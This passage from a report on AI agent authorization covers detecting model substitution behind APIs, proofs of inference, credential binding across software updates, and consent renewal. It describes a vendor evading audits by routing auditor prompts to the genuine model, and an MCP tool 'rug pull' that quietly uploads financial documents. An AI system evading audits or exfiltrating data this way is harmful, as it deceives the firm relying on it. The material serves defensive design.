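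Audits are also less reliable when the answers are short. Suppose 50 of 1,000 endpoints each take a tenth of their answers from the previous release, through the third-party provider. An audit with default settings would catch about 34 of the 50 and wrongly accuse at most two honest providers. With answers of at most 30 tokens and fixed settings, the detection rate falls to 33% and the highest false-alarm rate rises to 3.5%, so the audit would catch about 16 of the 50 and could wrongly accuse up to 33 honest providers. As many as two in three accusations would then be false.

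API-TAIL requires the claimed model's weights, so it cannot be used on closed models. For those, an auditor can compare a reseller's endpoint with the developer's official one. *KBF* (2026) does this by testing where each model's knowledge runs out. It detected all 155 substitutions tested across 16 endpoints and did not reject any of the 16 honest comparisons. With only 16 honest comparisons, however, an auditor would have a 5% chance of seeing no false alarms even if the true false-alarm rate were 17%. The method also cannot detect the developer changing the model behind its official endpoint, because the reference would change as well.

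Compression is harder to identify. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tried to distinguish endpoints that declared different numerical precision for the same model. On a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, its method scored 1.00 for a large Qwen model, 0.85 for a Llama model and 0.67 for a DeepSeek model. The endpoints belonged to different providers, so other differences between them could explain the results.

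All these tests assume that the auditor can question the model. But the firm talks to an agent that runs under the vendor's instructions, and the supplier may see only the orders the agent places. *AgentProv* warns that a test of ordinary text can wrongly flag an honest provider just because its system prompt differs. It instead presents the model with prepared situations and compares how often the model picks each tool. This suits an agent better, but the vendor would still have to let the auditor set up the situations.

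A vendor that recognises an audit can also evade it by sending the auditor's questions to Atlas 7.3 and everything else to the cheaper model. The auditor can make this harder by using prompts that resemble the firm's normal work and spreading them over several weeks. Even then, a passed audit is evidence about the sampled answers, which may not include the order on day 31.

Detection improves greatly if the vendor cooperates. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante et al., 2025), the provider records compact hashes of the model's internal activations as it answers. A verifier with the same weights can repeat the computation and detect a changed model, prompt or precision. Customers of a closed model can't do this check because they don't have the weights.

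### Proofs of inference and their cost

A proof of inference is a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced a given answer to a given prompt. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, which works like a fingerprint, then attaches a proof to each answer. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it does not reveal the weights. Unlike a trusted execution environment (TEE), a proof of inference does not require trust in a chip maker.

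Until recently these proofs were too slow to use. *DiFR* (2025) cites one system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model, so a proof for a 100-token purchase order would have taken about three days.

On 2 November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that it tested on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), FlashProve processes about 110 tokens per second on one H100 GPU. A request of 1,024 tokens therefore takes about nine seconds of GPU time when the prover batches many requests. The proof is about 19 MB, and an ordinary processor can check it in 17 to 21 seconds. Proving takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested.

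Several restrictions would prevent the firm's vendor from using FlashProve. It handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), and a few supplier quotes could exceed that. By default, a proof covers one generated token. An optional mode covers every token of a reply but uses a looser test.

FlashProve also proves the output of a version of the model that uses only integer arithmetic and always picks the most likely token. Providers normally use floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding can vary with the hardware and the number of requests in progress. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 stored replies from ordinary inference matched the integer version's top choice at every position. The vendor would have to serve the integer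 version to get usable proofs under the strict test. By the argument from evidence, the integer version is a new version, and the firm would want test results for it.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves an integer version of Qwen2.5-32B, whose most likely next token matches the original model's at 86.3% of positions. But the integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic, so integer versions may choose different words without being noticeably less capable.

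Sable handles longer contexts and covers the whole reply, including the random choices. A proof for 4,096 tokens takes 92.5 seconds on one GPU and costs about 6.4 cents. If the firm's agent made 20 model calls of that size per order, the proofs would cost:

20 × $0.064 = $1.28 per order

This is a small cost to protect a $4,800 order. The files are large, though, at about 135 MiB each or 2.6 GiB per order, and one processor core would need more than six minutes to check them. Sable's proofs are also not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights, so the system suits only open models.

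FlashProve-Next is Song's attempt to prove ordinary floating-point inference, with the hidden system prompt included in the commitment. That would cover more of an agent's configuration than the other two systems do. To save work, it checks only random samples of the computation, so it tolerates some cheating. At the default settings, a provider could substitute just under half of the generated tokens in every response and still pass. Song chose this threshold to catch wholesale replacement by a cheaper model, and a stricter limit of 10% would require about 6.6 times as much proving work. The smallest demonstration, on a 0.6-billion-parameter model, took 450 seconds of GPU time, so Song has not yet shown that the method is practical for a large model.

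When the weights are open, the customer can check the model with less computation. In *Maverick* (2026), a system unrelated to the Llama model of that name, the server does the large multiplications and the customer's computer checks them against small values derived from the weights. For Llama 4, whose weights take up about 400 GB, the customer stores 3.3 GB, and the server does no work beyond running the model. The firm could use this method to check the model for itself, but it would have to take part in the computation while the model runs.

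### What each arrangement allows

If the firm runs an open model itself, it knows which weights it loaded and needs proof only to convince others. The supplier may not ask for proof, since the firm has to pay for its own agent's mistakes.

Technical proof helps the firm most when the vendor runs open weights. The firm can look up the right hash and demand hardware evidence, or it can compare the vendor's answers with those from its own copy of the model. But the vendor has to agree to provide the hardware evidence, and a small customer may not have enough influence to insist on it.

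With a closed model, the firm usually depends on what the vendor and the model's developer report. Song dismisses signed receipts because they come from the party under suspicion. That objection holds if the firm suspects the developer, but more often it is worried about the agent vendor, which sits between the firm and the developer. If the developer signed each answer together with the exact model version, a vendor that had switched to a cheaper model could not produce a receipt for Atlas 7.3. Because the signature would cover the answer, the vendor also could not reuse a receipt from another task. Signing would take much less computation than a cryptographic proof, and would protect the firm from the vendor but not from the developer.

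| | Open weights run by the principal | Open weights run by a vendor | Closed model behind an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct inspection | The principal can hash the weights; the supplier has only its word | The principal can hash the public file, but not what the vendor has loaded | The principal sees a version name |
| Hardware evidence | Can show the supplier which weights are loaded | Can show both the principal and the supplier, if the vendor uses a TEE | Requires the model's developer to run a TEE and publish a hash |
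| Tests of answers | The principal does not need them | Detect most substitutes, but often miss the previous release | Can compare a reseller with the official endpoint, but cannot check that endpoint |
| Proof of inference | Costs cents per request for a 32-billion-parameter model in integer form | The same, if the vendor serves the integer form | Research prototypes; Anthropic has announced no commercial use |
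| Prompts and tools | The principal sets them | Known only if the vendor discloses them or includes them in the evidence | Known only if the vendor discloses them or includes them in the evidence |
| Quality of future decisions | Not proved | Not proved | Not proved |

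## How earlier software kept secrets and permissions across updates

Even perfect proof that Atlas 8.0 had replaced Atlas 7.3 would not settle whether the agent should keep its credentials. Designers of older systems faced a similar decision whenever a program that held a secret or permission was updated. Some tied the secret to the exact program, but most tied it to whoever signed the program and added rules about old versions and new permissions.

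### Intel SGX: the program or its signer

Intel Software Guard Extensions (SGX) let a program run in an enclave, an area of memory that the processor protects from the rest of the computer. The program loses this memory when it closes, so to keep a secret for later, it has to encrypt the secret and store it on disk, which Intel calls sealing. The processor derives the sealing key from the enclave's identity and a secret in the chip that Intel says it does not know (Intel, 2016).

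*Innovative Technology for CPU Based Attestation and Sealing* (Anati, Gueron and colleagues, 2013) describes two identities a developer can choose from. One is a hash of the enclave's contents and layout, so any change to the code produces a different sealing key. The other is a hash of the signer's public key, which is the same for every program the signer releases.

Suppose the buying agent's operator keeps the agent's private key in a small signing program inside an enclave. It finds that version 1.0 of this program could leak the key, and it releases version 2.0 to fix the flaw. If version 1.0 sealed the key to its exact measurement, the following happens:

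1. The operator installs version 2.0. The processor gives it a different sealing key, so it cannot open the old file.
2. The operator has to supply a new private key, unless it arranged for version 1.0 to hand over the old one before closing.
3. If somebody reinstalls version 1.0, it gets its original sealing key back and can open the old file.

Anati and colleagues recommend this method for data that nobody should use after a vulnerability is found. If the secret is a login credential, for example, the service can revoke it and issue a new one to the repaired program.

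Sealing to the signer makes updates easier. The signer gives each release a security version number, and Intel's developer guide adds a product number, which keeps the signer's different products apart. A program with signer *S*, product number *P* and security version *v* can obtain the sealing key for (*S′*, *P′*, *v′*) only if:

*S′* = *S*, *P′* = *P* and *v′* ≤ *v*

If version 1.0 has security version 1 and version 2.0 has security version 2, the same update goes as follows:

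1. Version 2.0 requests the sealing key for security version 1 and opens the old file.
2. It seals its new data under security version 2.
3. If somebody reinstalls version 1.0, it cannot obtain the sealing key for security version 2, so it cannot open the new data.

But version 1.0 can still open any surviving copy of the old file, so sealing the same private key again under version 2 would not protect it from the flawed program. The operator also has to replace the private key and ask the authorization server to stop accepting the old one.

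The security version need not change with every release. If version 1.1 only corrects a spelling mistake, the operator can leave the security version at 1, and each release can open the other's files. A person decides which changes matter, so correcting a typo need not revoke authority, but this requires trust in that person's judgement. Anati and colleagues leave it to the developer to tell customers which product versions are equally secure.

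Intel's simplest sealing function ties data to the enclave's signer by default, so a developer who wants to tie it to the exact code has to choose that option. Anyone can modify an enclave and sign it again with another key. The processor will run the modified enclave, so whoever sends it a secret must first check that it has the expected signer.

SGX also lets the computer's owner cut off the signer's programs from their sealed secrets. The owner can change one stored value, which changes every sealing key on the machine, and can regain access by restoring the old value. This resembles a principal's right to withdraw a grant, but it affects all the sealed secrets at once.

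### Disk keys that break when the firmware changes

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip that can hold a disk's encryption key and release it only if the computer has started with the expected software. During startup, the computer hashes each component and sends the hash to the TPM, which adds it to one of several registers:

new value = *H*(old value ‖ hash of the component)

Here ‖ means joining two values. Each value depends on the previous one, so changing any component or the loading order changes the final value.

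The Linux system software collection systemd includes a disk enrolment tool whose manual page lists what each register covers. Register 0 covers the computer's core firmware and changes with every firmware update. Register 7 covers the Secure Boot settings, including the certificates that determine whose software the computer may start. It usually stays the same when a trusted signer releases new software. The manual therefore advises against locking a disk to register 0 and generally recommends checks based on certificates, because they are less likely to fail after an update.

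BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, shows what can go wrong with exact measurements. Microsoft tells Windows 10 users to suspend BitLocker before they install firmware updates from the computer's manufacturer. Otherwise, the computer requires a recovery key at every restart, and a user without one can lose data. If the user suspends BitLocker through the Control Panel, it stays off until the user turns it back on, so a check that is too strict about updates can leave the disk unprotected if the user forgets.

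According to Microsoft's *Percent of machines updated and successfully unlocked bitlocker recovery*, the most common reason for a recovery request after a firmware update is that BitLocker cannot use the measurements in register 7, the Secure Boot register it would normally use. It then relies on an older set that includes register 0, which the update has changed.

In *systemd-cryptenroll with TPM2* on the systemd-devel mailing list, a systemd developer objects more broadly that locking a disk to exact measurements prevents updates to the measured components, which have bugs and need updating. An operator that kept a faulty model to preserve its credentials would have the same problem.

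The alternative is to lock the disk to a signing key. Whoever holds the signing key signs a list of acceptable register values, and the TPM releases the disk key if the list has a valid signature and the computer's registers match it. An operating system vendor can sign a new list with each update. According to the tpm2-tools manual page *tpm2_policyauthorize(1)*, the policy attached to the secret identifies the signer, so it stays the same when the acceptable values change.

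Several signed lists can be valid at once. Planas (2026), in *Dropping pcr-oracle in user space Full Disk Encryption*, counts this as an advantage for openSUSE, a version of Linux, because a user may want to start the computer from an older snapshot. But it also lets an attacker go back to a vulnerable version:

1. The attacker copies the current startup software and its signed list from the unencrypted part of the disk.
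2. The attacker waits until somebody publishes a security flaw in that software.
3. The attacker puts the old files back. The signature is still valid, so the TPM releases the disk key to the vulnerable software.

The user could prevent this by creating a new signing key and re-enrolling the computer, but Planas considers that far from ideal. A newer method stores the current policy in the TPM's memory, protected by a recovery PIN, so restoring old files from the disk does not restore the old policy. Some chips lack the function this requires, which the TPM standard added in 2016. Planas says the next version of openSUSE's enrolment tool will drop the older method anyway.

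A FOSDEM presentation about systemd describes how to give the computer's owner as much control as the vendor. TPMs do not easily combine a policy stored in the chip with a policy signed by the vendor, so the proposed solution is to split the disk key and protect one part with each policy. In principle, an agent's authority could also require approval from both the operator and the principal, but then every update would need two approvals unless one party approved a range of versions in advance.

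### Apple's signers and Android's permissions

Apple's code signing system gives each program a designated requirement, which is a rule for recognising other versions of the same program. In simplified form, the requirement for a desktop version of the buying agent could be:

```
identifier "example.operator.buying-agent"
and anchor apple generic
and certificate leaf[subject.OU] = "A1B2C3D4E5"
```

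An updated program meets this requirement if it has the same identifier and its certificate comes from Apple and belongs to the same developer team. macOS can use the requirement to decide whether the program may still read a stored password or use the microphone, so the user doesn't have to approve every update, even though each one has a different hash.

If a developer signs a program without a certificate, macOS cannot establish the program's origin, so by default it falls back on identifying the program by the hash of that exact build. Each new build then counts as a different program and may have to request access again.

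Android checks both the signer and the permissions when an app is updated. A phone accepts an update only if the update has the same package name as the installed app and an accepted signing certificate. The phone also normally refuses to replace an app with an older version. Android compares versions using a whole number called the version code, which is separate from the version name that users see. This avoids the errors of comparing versions as text.

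Since Android 6.0, apps have requested sensitive permissions while they run. If the user has let a shopping app use the camera, the app can usually keep that permission after an update without asking again. If the new version also uses the microphone, the user sees a new request.

Whether an update must ask the user for new permissions depends on how Android classifies them. An app that may read the user's contacts can also gain permission to change them without a new dialogue, because both permissions belong to the same group. Android grants ordinary internet access without asking. If an app can read contacts but has no internet access, an update could add that access and upload the contacts without the user seeing a new request, even though the two permissions together are much riskier than either alone.

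### The version field OAuth already has

OAuth has separated a program's identity from its version since 2015. RFC 7591, the standard for registering OAuth clients automatically, defines two optional fields for this purpose. The operator's registration might include:

```
"client_name": "Buying Agent",
"software_id": "7d1e40c2-93ab",
"software_version": "2.4.1"
```

The developer assigns `software_id`, which should stay the same across installations and updates. The `software_version` should change with any update. The authorization server issues a separate `client_id` for the registration, so two companies that install the same program can have different `client_id` values but the same `software_id`.

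These fields would help a service find every installation of a faulty release, but they are much less useful for setting a minimum version. The standard defines only an equality check for version strings, so an authorization server that wanted to require version 2.4 or later would have to agree on a numbering system with the developer.

The fields may also not show the change from Atlas 7.3 to Atlas 8.0. If the operator treats the model as an outside service, the operator's own software is still version 2.4.1. An operator could include the model in its version string, but the standard does not require this, and it does not specify that existing grants should end when the version changes.

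After registration, the authorization server learns about a later version only if the operator updates the registration or creates another one. The server also has to rely on the client's own claims about the registered details unless a trusted publisher signs them in what the standard calls a software statement.

### ETDI and tools that change after approval

Agents face the same problem with outside tools, which they often find and call through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). After a user approves a harmless tool, its provider may change what it does, which security researchers call a rug pull. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes an Enhanced Tool Definition Interface to prevent this.

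Under ETDI, the provider signs a definition that contains the tool's name, description, inputs and outputs, version and required permissions. Any change to the definition requires a new signed version. The software that connects the agent to the tool stores the approved version with a hash of the definition, then checks each definition it receives:

| Definition received | What happens |
|---|---|
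| Invalid signature | The software rejects the tool |
| New tool | The user has to approve it |
| Approved version, same content | The tool remains approved |
| Approved version, changed content | The software logs possible tampering, and the user has to approve the new content |
| Newer version | The user has to approve it |
| Older version | The software logs a warning, and local policy decides whether to allow it |

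This is stricter than Android's rule because the user has to approve every newer version, even one that only fixes a bug. Elsewhere, Bhatt and colleagues emphasise changes to permissions and to the tool's inputs and outputs, but their example code requires approval for any new version. The code also leaves rollback unresolved. If local policy allows an older version, the code records that version as the approved one.

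ETDI may still miss the attack that Bhatt and colleagues use as an example. A user approves a wallpaper tool, and weeks later the provider changes the code on its server so that the tool also uploads financial documents, but still calls it version 1.0. ETDI requires a new version for such a change, but the user's software can hash only the definition it receives, not the server code.

The definition can include a hash of the technical description of the tool's interface, which would reveal a change to its inputs or outputs. But the wallpaper tool could upload the documents without changing its interface. The signature would still be valid, so blocking access to the documents folder would depend on software that limited the tool to its approved permissions, which might still work.

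### What these systems have in common

Most of these systems let an updated program keep its access if it has the same signer. Several also set a minimum version or ask the user again when the program requests more permissions.

| System | What must stay the same | Protection against old versions | When the user has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGX, sealed to the signer | Signer and product number | Minimum security version | Never |
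| TPM, with signed measurements | Signing key | None, unless the TPM stores the current policy | Only if the check fails and the computer requests a recovery key |
| Apple code signing | Signer and program identifier | None in the usual requirement | When the program requests new access |
| Android | Signer and package name | Version code | When an app requests a sensitive permission it lacks |
| OAuth client registration | Software identifier, if provided | None in the standard | The authorization server decides |
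| ETDI | Tool identifier and a valid provider signature | Depends on local policy | For every new version or changed definition |

Android comes closest to combining all three rules, each of which covers a gap in the others. Checking the signature blocks an impostor's update but not an old, vulnerable release from the same signer. Requiring a minimum version blocks the old release but does not stop a new one from asking for more access. The request for new permissions reveals the added access, provided the permissions are specific enough.

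Atlas 8.0 would probably pass the three rules for the firm's agent. The operator is the same, the version is newer, and `orders.create.max5000` is still the only permission to place orders. It is less clear whether it should pass, because each rule provides weaker evidence about a model than about most ordinary software.

### Where the rules fail for AI models

A signature shows who released a version but doesn't show that it behaves like the previous one. This is also true of ordinary software, but the developer can usually read the changed code and test whether the program still does its job. The signing program in the SGX example only has to protect a key and sign valid requests. Atlas's developer, by contrast, can honestly sign version 8.0 without knowing how it will choose packaging suppliers under this operator's instructions.

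It is also unclear whose signature the firm should require. Accepting anything the operator signs protects the firm from outsiders but otherwise has the same weakness as relationship binding. If the firm instead requires a signature from Atlas's developer, a much smaller model from the same developer could pass the check. A product number like the one in SGX would distinguish the two models, but it would not cover the operator's prompt and tools.

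Minimum versions work well when a new release fixes a known flaw and is otherwise at least as safe. For example, an operator could reasonably exclude every release with a serious prompt-injection weakness. But different safety tests can rank model versions differently, as OpenAI's and AISI's opposite results for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra showed. A single security version number cannot represent both results, so someone would have to decide which risk matters more for the task.

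Rollback is also more useful for models than the TPM example suggests. If Atlas 8.0 starts placing bad orders, going back to Atlas 7.3 may be the safest response, but a minimum version that rose with every release would prevent that. SGX's separate security version avoids this problem if the signer raises it only for fixes that should rule out older releases. Even then, a model that resists attacks better may be worse at buying, and the operator would have to choose between the two.

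The rule about new permissions fails when a model uses its existing permissions differently. Suppose Atlas 7.3 placed two orders a day at an average of $300 each, and Atlas 8.0 places four at an average of $900:

2 × $300 = $600 a day before the change

4 × $900 = $3,600 a day after it

Spending is six times higher, but every order is within the $5,000 cap and no permission has changed. Android's rule would not trigger a new permission request, and every order would pass the supplier's permission check.

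Zhou and Zhang (2026) argue in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that if a tool starts to send data to an outside service, the system should reassess whether the user's grant covers this, even if the tool's name and inputs are the same. They suggest describing each tool's effects, including what data it may send and to whom, so that software can compare those effects with the approved policy. Somebody would have to update the description when the tool changed, and an incomplete description could let unauthorised behaviour through.

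This is harder for models because the operator may not know what has changed. An honest provider could have reported that the wallpaper tool uploaded documents, because somebody wrote the code to do it. But a model can become more willing to place large orders without anyone intending or noticing the change. An operator required to declare every important difference could therefore declare only those it had found in tests.

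The older methods still suit the ordinary software around the model. The operator could seal the agent's private key to its own signing program, set a minimum security version for that program, and replace the model without moving the key. This would protect the key from thieves and from old versions of the signing program. But after an update from Atlas 7.3 to Atlas 8.0, the program would keep signing orders with the same key, even if the new model's orders were bad.

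## What repeated requests for consent cost

The simplest way to stop Atlas 8.0 from inheriting its predecessor's authority without a review is to ask the purchasing manager again. Re-consent, in this sense, is a request to the principal to approve a grant again. Re-attestation is a fresh statement by software about what the agent now runs, and nobody at the firm has to answer it. (What Kadaboina calls re-consent is closer to re-attestation, because the agent does it alone.)

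A request for consent interrupts the manager's work, and also the agent's if the credential lapses until she answers. Re-attestation can also cause a lapse, for instance when the verifier has not yet added the new model to its list. But the manager may approve a request without thinking about it, a risk that re-attestation doesn't have.

A hurried approval can leave the firm worse off than no request at all. If nobody had asked the manager about the new model, Atlas 8.0, and the agent then placed a bad order, she could object that she had approved an agent running Atlas 7.3. Once she has clicked "approve", the operator can show that she accepted the new model, even if she spent only three seconds on the page.

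### How many requests one agent would generate

If every service asks separately about every update, the number of requests a year is:

requests = services × updates

If an agent uses ten services and its model is updated six times a year, its principal will receive 60 requests for consent a year. Six updates is an assumption, and the true number depends on the developer and the operator. AISI's published comparisons from 2026 include four OpenAI models (GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra), so an operator that used each in turn would have changed model three times. An operator that keeps one dated version until the developer retires it might change once a year or less.

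The rule for when to ask matters more than the exact release rate:

| Rule | Calculation | Requests a year |
|---|---|---|
| Each service asks about every model update | 10 × 6 | 60 |
| Each service asks, but only two of the six updates count | 10 × 2 | 20 |
| One approval covers all services, for every update | 1 × 6 | 6 |
| One approval covers all services, and only two updates count | 1 × 2 | 2 |
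| Each service asks about every model update and a weekly prompt edit | 10 × (6 + 52) | 580 |

A firm with five such agents would get 300 requests a year under the first rule, more than one per working day. A single agent that dealt with 40 suppliers instead of ten services would generate 240 requests a year.

The requests would also arrive in bunches. On day 30, all ten services would request the manager's consent to the same move from Atlas 7.3 to Atlas 8.0. Combining the requests would lose little information, since she would learn nothing about the model from the tenth that she hadn't learned from the first. But she could no longer treat services differently, such as by letting the new model request quotes everywhere but place orders with only two suppliers. A single page with a checkbox for each service would preserve that choice, although she would probably approve all ten.

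Fewer requests leave more time for each. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Regulator Assessment* (2021) assumed a reading speed of 100 words a minute when estimating how long companies' staff would need to read new rules. If the manager is willing to spend 20 minutes a year on model updates, she has 20 seconds for each of 60 requests, enough to read about 33 words at that speed. With six requests, she has more than three minutes for each. With two, she has ten minutes for each, enough to read 1,000 words or look through some sample orders.

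### Approvals without reading

People who see the same harmless request many times tend to stop attending to it, which psychologists call habituation. This can be reasonable. Suppose one update in 20 is bad for the firm. About 36% of managers (0.95^20) would then have no bad update in their first 20, which would give them some reason to expect the next one to be harmless too.

Kadaboina recalls that users spent a median of under four seconds on a terms-acceptance screen. At the FCA's assumed reading speed, four seconds is enough for about seven words. The system blocked users' sessions until they accepted the latest terms, and it stored each acceptance with a pointer to the exact version and to the user's previous acceptance. The company could prove who had accepted which terms and when, but not that anyone had understood them.

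This is one practitioner's memory of one system, and Kadaboina does not name the company or give the number of users. People may also read more carefully when authorising purchases than when accepting terms of service to open an app they want to use. But the manager would be in a similar position to the app users if her agent had stopped and one click would restart it.

The manager could approve nearly every request and still be reading them all. If 57 of 60 updates are harmless, a manager who reads every request and refuses the three bad ones approves 95%, while one who approves everything without reading approves 100%. The operator would learn more from how many of the bad updates she refuses. With her prior agreement, it could measure this by occasionally sending a test request for a change she should refuse, which would have no effect if she approved it.

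Better records do not solve the problem either. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an individual proposal to the IETF, would put a signed record of the user's consent in the access token. The example record contains the text on the user's screen ("Add items under $50 to cart"), the user's button click and its time. This makes it harder for an operator to invent an approval or misstate its terms. The example does not include the time at which the text appeared, so nobody could tell whether the user took four seconds or four minutes to approve. An authorization server could easily record that time too, but a long delay might only mean that the manager was away from the screen.

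### The UK's 90-day rule

Open banking is the closest thing to a natural experiment on repeated requests. It lets people give outside companies access to their bank accounts, so that a budgeting app, for example, can show transactions from several banks. EU law requires strong customer authentication, typically a password and a code on a phone, whenever a customer looks at a payment account online. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts the technical rules, concluded that a check at every access would make such apps commercially unviable. It therefore let banks skip the check if the customer had authenticated at the first access and at least every 90 days after that (EBA, *Final Report on Draft RTS Amending the RTS on SCA&CSC*, 2022).

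The rules took effect in September 2019, and the UK kept them after it left the EU. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes their aim as limiting the risk of unauthorised access to customer data. Customers had to authenticate again every 90 days, even if the app, the bank and the permissions had not changed.

Banks could choose whether to use the exemption. The EBA found that some required customers to authenticate every 90 days, some more often, and some at every access. A customer with accounts at several banks had to authenticate at each one, often on different days. With four banks and four renewals a year, a customer would have to sign in 16 times a year to keep using one app. Similarly, if an agent's credentials were tied to a model version, the number of renewals would be the number of services multiplied by the number of model updates.

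Many customers did not renew. One trade association told the FCA that providers were losing around 20–40% of customers at the 90-day mark, according to Finextra's *FCA boosts open banking by removing 3 month re-authentication requirement*. Members of the Financial Data and Technology Association (FDATA), which lobbies for such providers, collected data in mid-2020 and found losses between 13% and 65%, depending on the type of business. The head of FDATA's European branch gives these figures in The Paypers' *The detrimental impact of SCA and 90-day reauthentication*.

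FDATA also gives a breakdown for one provider. Out of every 1,000 customers, its percentages work out roughly as follows:

| What the customer did | Customers |
|---|---|
| Authenticated at day 90 | 269 |
| Reconnected later | 404 |
| Did not reconnect, but logged in to the app after day 90 | At least 164 |
| Did not reconnect or log in | At most 163 |

Only about 27% of customers renewed on time. At least half of those who never renewed came back to the app, so they apparently still wanted something from it. FinTech Futures' *The demise of the 90-day rule and the future of open banking* attributes most losses to customers who forgot to renew or did not know they had to, and FDATA adds that the banks' systems sometimes failed during the process. The providers had a commercial interest in showing that the rule was harmful, so the percentages may overstate the harm, but forgetting plausibly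 explains much of the loss.

The FCA proposed ending the requirement in January 2021. It received 90 responses and assessed three as opposing the removal and two as favouring going further. It published the final rules on 29 November 2021 (*PS21/19*, 2021). They came into force on 26 March 2022, and the FCA wanted banks to adopt the change widely by 30 September, according to Open Banking Limited's *FCA updates guidance on 90-day Strong Customer Authentication* (2022).

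In the UK, the app's provider still has to ask customers every 90 days whether they want to continue, but customers no longer have to sign in again at each bank. This is close to the third row of the earlier table, in which one approval covers all services.

After a consultation that drew 1,278 responses, the EBA kept the sign-in at each bank but extended the interval from 90 to 180 days. It also required banks to apply the exemption when a customer uses an app of this kind. Some respondents wanted to stay at 90 days because they feared more fraud, while others asked for a year or for no renewal at all. A bank may still demand authentication at any time if it has objective reasons to suspect unauthorised access.

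It is hard to say how much the UK's change helped. The FCA put the one-off cost of IT work and project management at about £3.3 million across 746 firms, but did not estimate the benefit because it knew of no data that would predict how much customer losses would fall. Open Banking Limited's *Open Banking Impact Report* (2023) estimates that the share of online banking customers who used open banking rose from 9–10% in March 2022 to 10–11% in December. The share was flat at about 10.5% from September, the month by which the FCA wanted the change in place.

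The number of regulated providers with live services fell from 161 in March 2022 to 151 in June 2023, while the number of firms working as their agents rose from 141 to 208, according to Open Banking Limited's *The Open Banking Impact Report* (2023). Open banking had 13.3 million active users by March 2025, according to *OBL Impact Report 7* (2025).

These totals can't show whether the rule change worked. They include people who use open banking only to make payments, which the 90-day exemption did not cover, and they mix new customers with old ones. A proper test would compare how many customers stayed past day 90 before and after the change.

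### How far this applies to agents

The open banking evidence is mainly about lapses. It suggests that if an agent's access depends on a person answering in time, many grants will end because somebody forgot, without anyone objecting. It is little evidence of how often people approve carelessly, because the providers counted customers who did not authenticate and did not measure how many authenticated without thinking.

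An agent could be easier to disrupt than a budgeting app because its task may need several services at once. If each of ten connections had an independent 20% chance of lapsing at an update, the chance that all ten stayed active would be 0.8^10, or about 11%. The true chance would be higher because the lapses would not be independent: one manager would answer all ten requests, probably in one sitting. A purchasing manager is also likely to notice that the boxes have stopped arriving sooner than a consumer notices that a budgeting app is out of date.

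The harm from a lapse would differ too. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the FCA worried that people would make financial decisions based on old account information. A buying agent that loses its access may leave the firm without packaging, which is more disruptive but much easier to detect.

Regulators' reasons for allowing less frequent requests are harder to apply to AI agents. The EBA accepted fewer checks partly because the apps could see only balances and recent transactions, whereas the firm's agent can commit the firm to orders of up to $5,000. The apps' providers are also regulated companies that must identify themselves to the bank with a certificate at each access and monitor for fraud. An ordinary agent vendor may have no such duties, so a customer who agrees to fewer requests may have to write some of these duties into the contract.

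Open banking customers also had nothing new to consider at day 90. A request triggered by a change of model could at least give the manager new information, so she might take it more seriously than one triggered by the calendar. Better evidence may come if agents start to make payments through open banking, which the UK government anticipates in HM Treasury's *Modernising payment services regulation*.

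### What the manager could judge from a notice

Suppose the request reads: "Your agent's model will change from Atlas 7.3 to Atlas 8.0. Approve?" The manager can decide whether she trusts the operator and whether this is a bad week for a change, but she can't judge whether Atlas 8.0 buys boxes well. The developer's general test results wouldn't help much, since she can't infer from a higher mathematics score how the model chooses suppliers.

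A useful notice would describe the effect on her own purchases. The operator could give the new model the firm's stock records and supplier quotes from the first 30 days, without permission to place orders, and compare the results. The invented figures here match the earlier example in which Atlas 8.0 spent six times as much:

```
Buying agent: proposed change of model on 30 June

Now: Atlas 7.3         Proposed: Atlas 8.0
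Permissions: no change (orders up to $5,000)

Test on your first 30 days of purchasing:
                     Atlas 7.3     Atlas 8.0
  Orders                    60           120
  Average order           $300          $900
  Total spending       $18,000      $108,000
  [See the orders that differ]

If you do not answer by 14 July, the agent will be able
to request quotes but not place orders.

[Approve]  [Approve with a lower cap]  [Keep Atlas 7.3]
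```

This takes about a minute at the FCA's assumed reading speed. The manager needs no knowledge of language models to see that $108,000 is too much to spend on packaging in a month. If the two columns were almost the same, she would have some reason to approve the update.

People forget, so the last line of the text says that if she does nothing, the agent will keep only the less risky half of its job. It also gives a date instead of the number of days remaining. In its guidance for screens where customers manage their consents, Open Banking Limited reports that some people found a countdown helpful but most found an expiry date clearer.

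The test has weaknesses. A replay cannot fully reproduce a negotiation, because suppliers wrote their old messages in reply to Atlas 7.3 and might have answered Atlas 8.0 differently. A month of purchases is also too short to show rare failures. The operator runs the test and wants the manager to say yes, so it has a reason to choose a flattering month. The manager can use the link to the differing orders to check a few herself, and for a much larger grant the firm could ask someone else to run the test.

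For an urgent overnight fix, the notice could arrive afterwards, with the same comparison and a way to withdraw.

### The case for asking anyway

The Financial Services Consumer Panel (2021), which represents consumers' interests to the FCA, opposed removing the 90-day sign-in completely. It accepted that renewing every account so often might be too cumbersome, but argued for keeping some friction because it helps ensure that customers know about the access and agree to it. The Panel suggested renewal every six months or every year. In between, banks would send reminders every 90 days that listed the terms and explained how to withdraw consent.

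The best argument for repeated requests concerns people who have stopped paying attention. If they do not respond, the provider loses access to their data. In FDATA's example, up to 163 of every 1,000 customers neither reconnected nor logged in again. Many had probably abandoned the app, and ending its access to their bank accounts was the right result, although FDATA counts them as losses. Similarly, a buying agent might keep placing orders after the manager who set it up had left the firm, and an unanswered renewal request would stop it.

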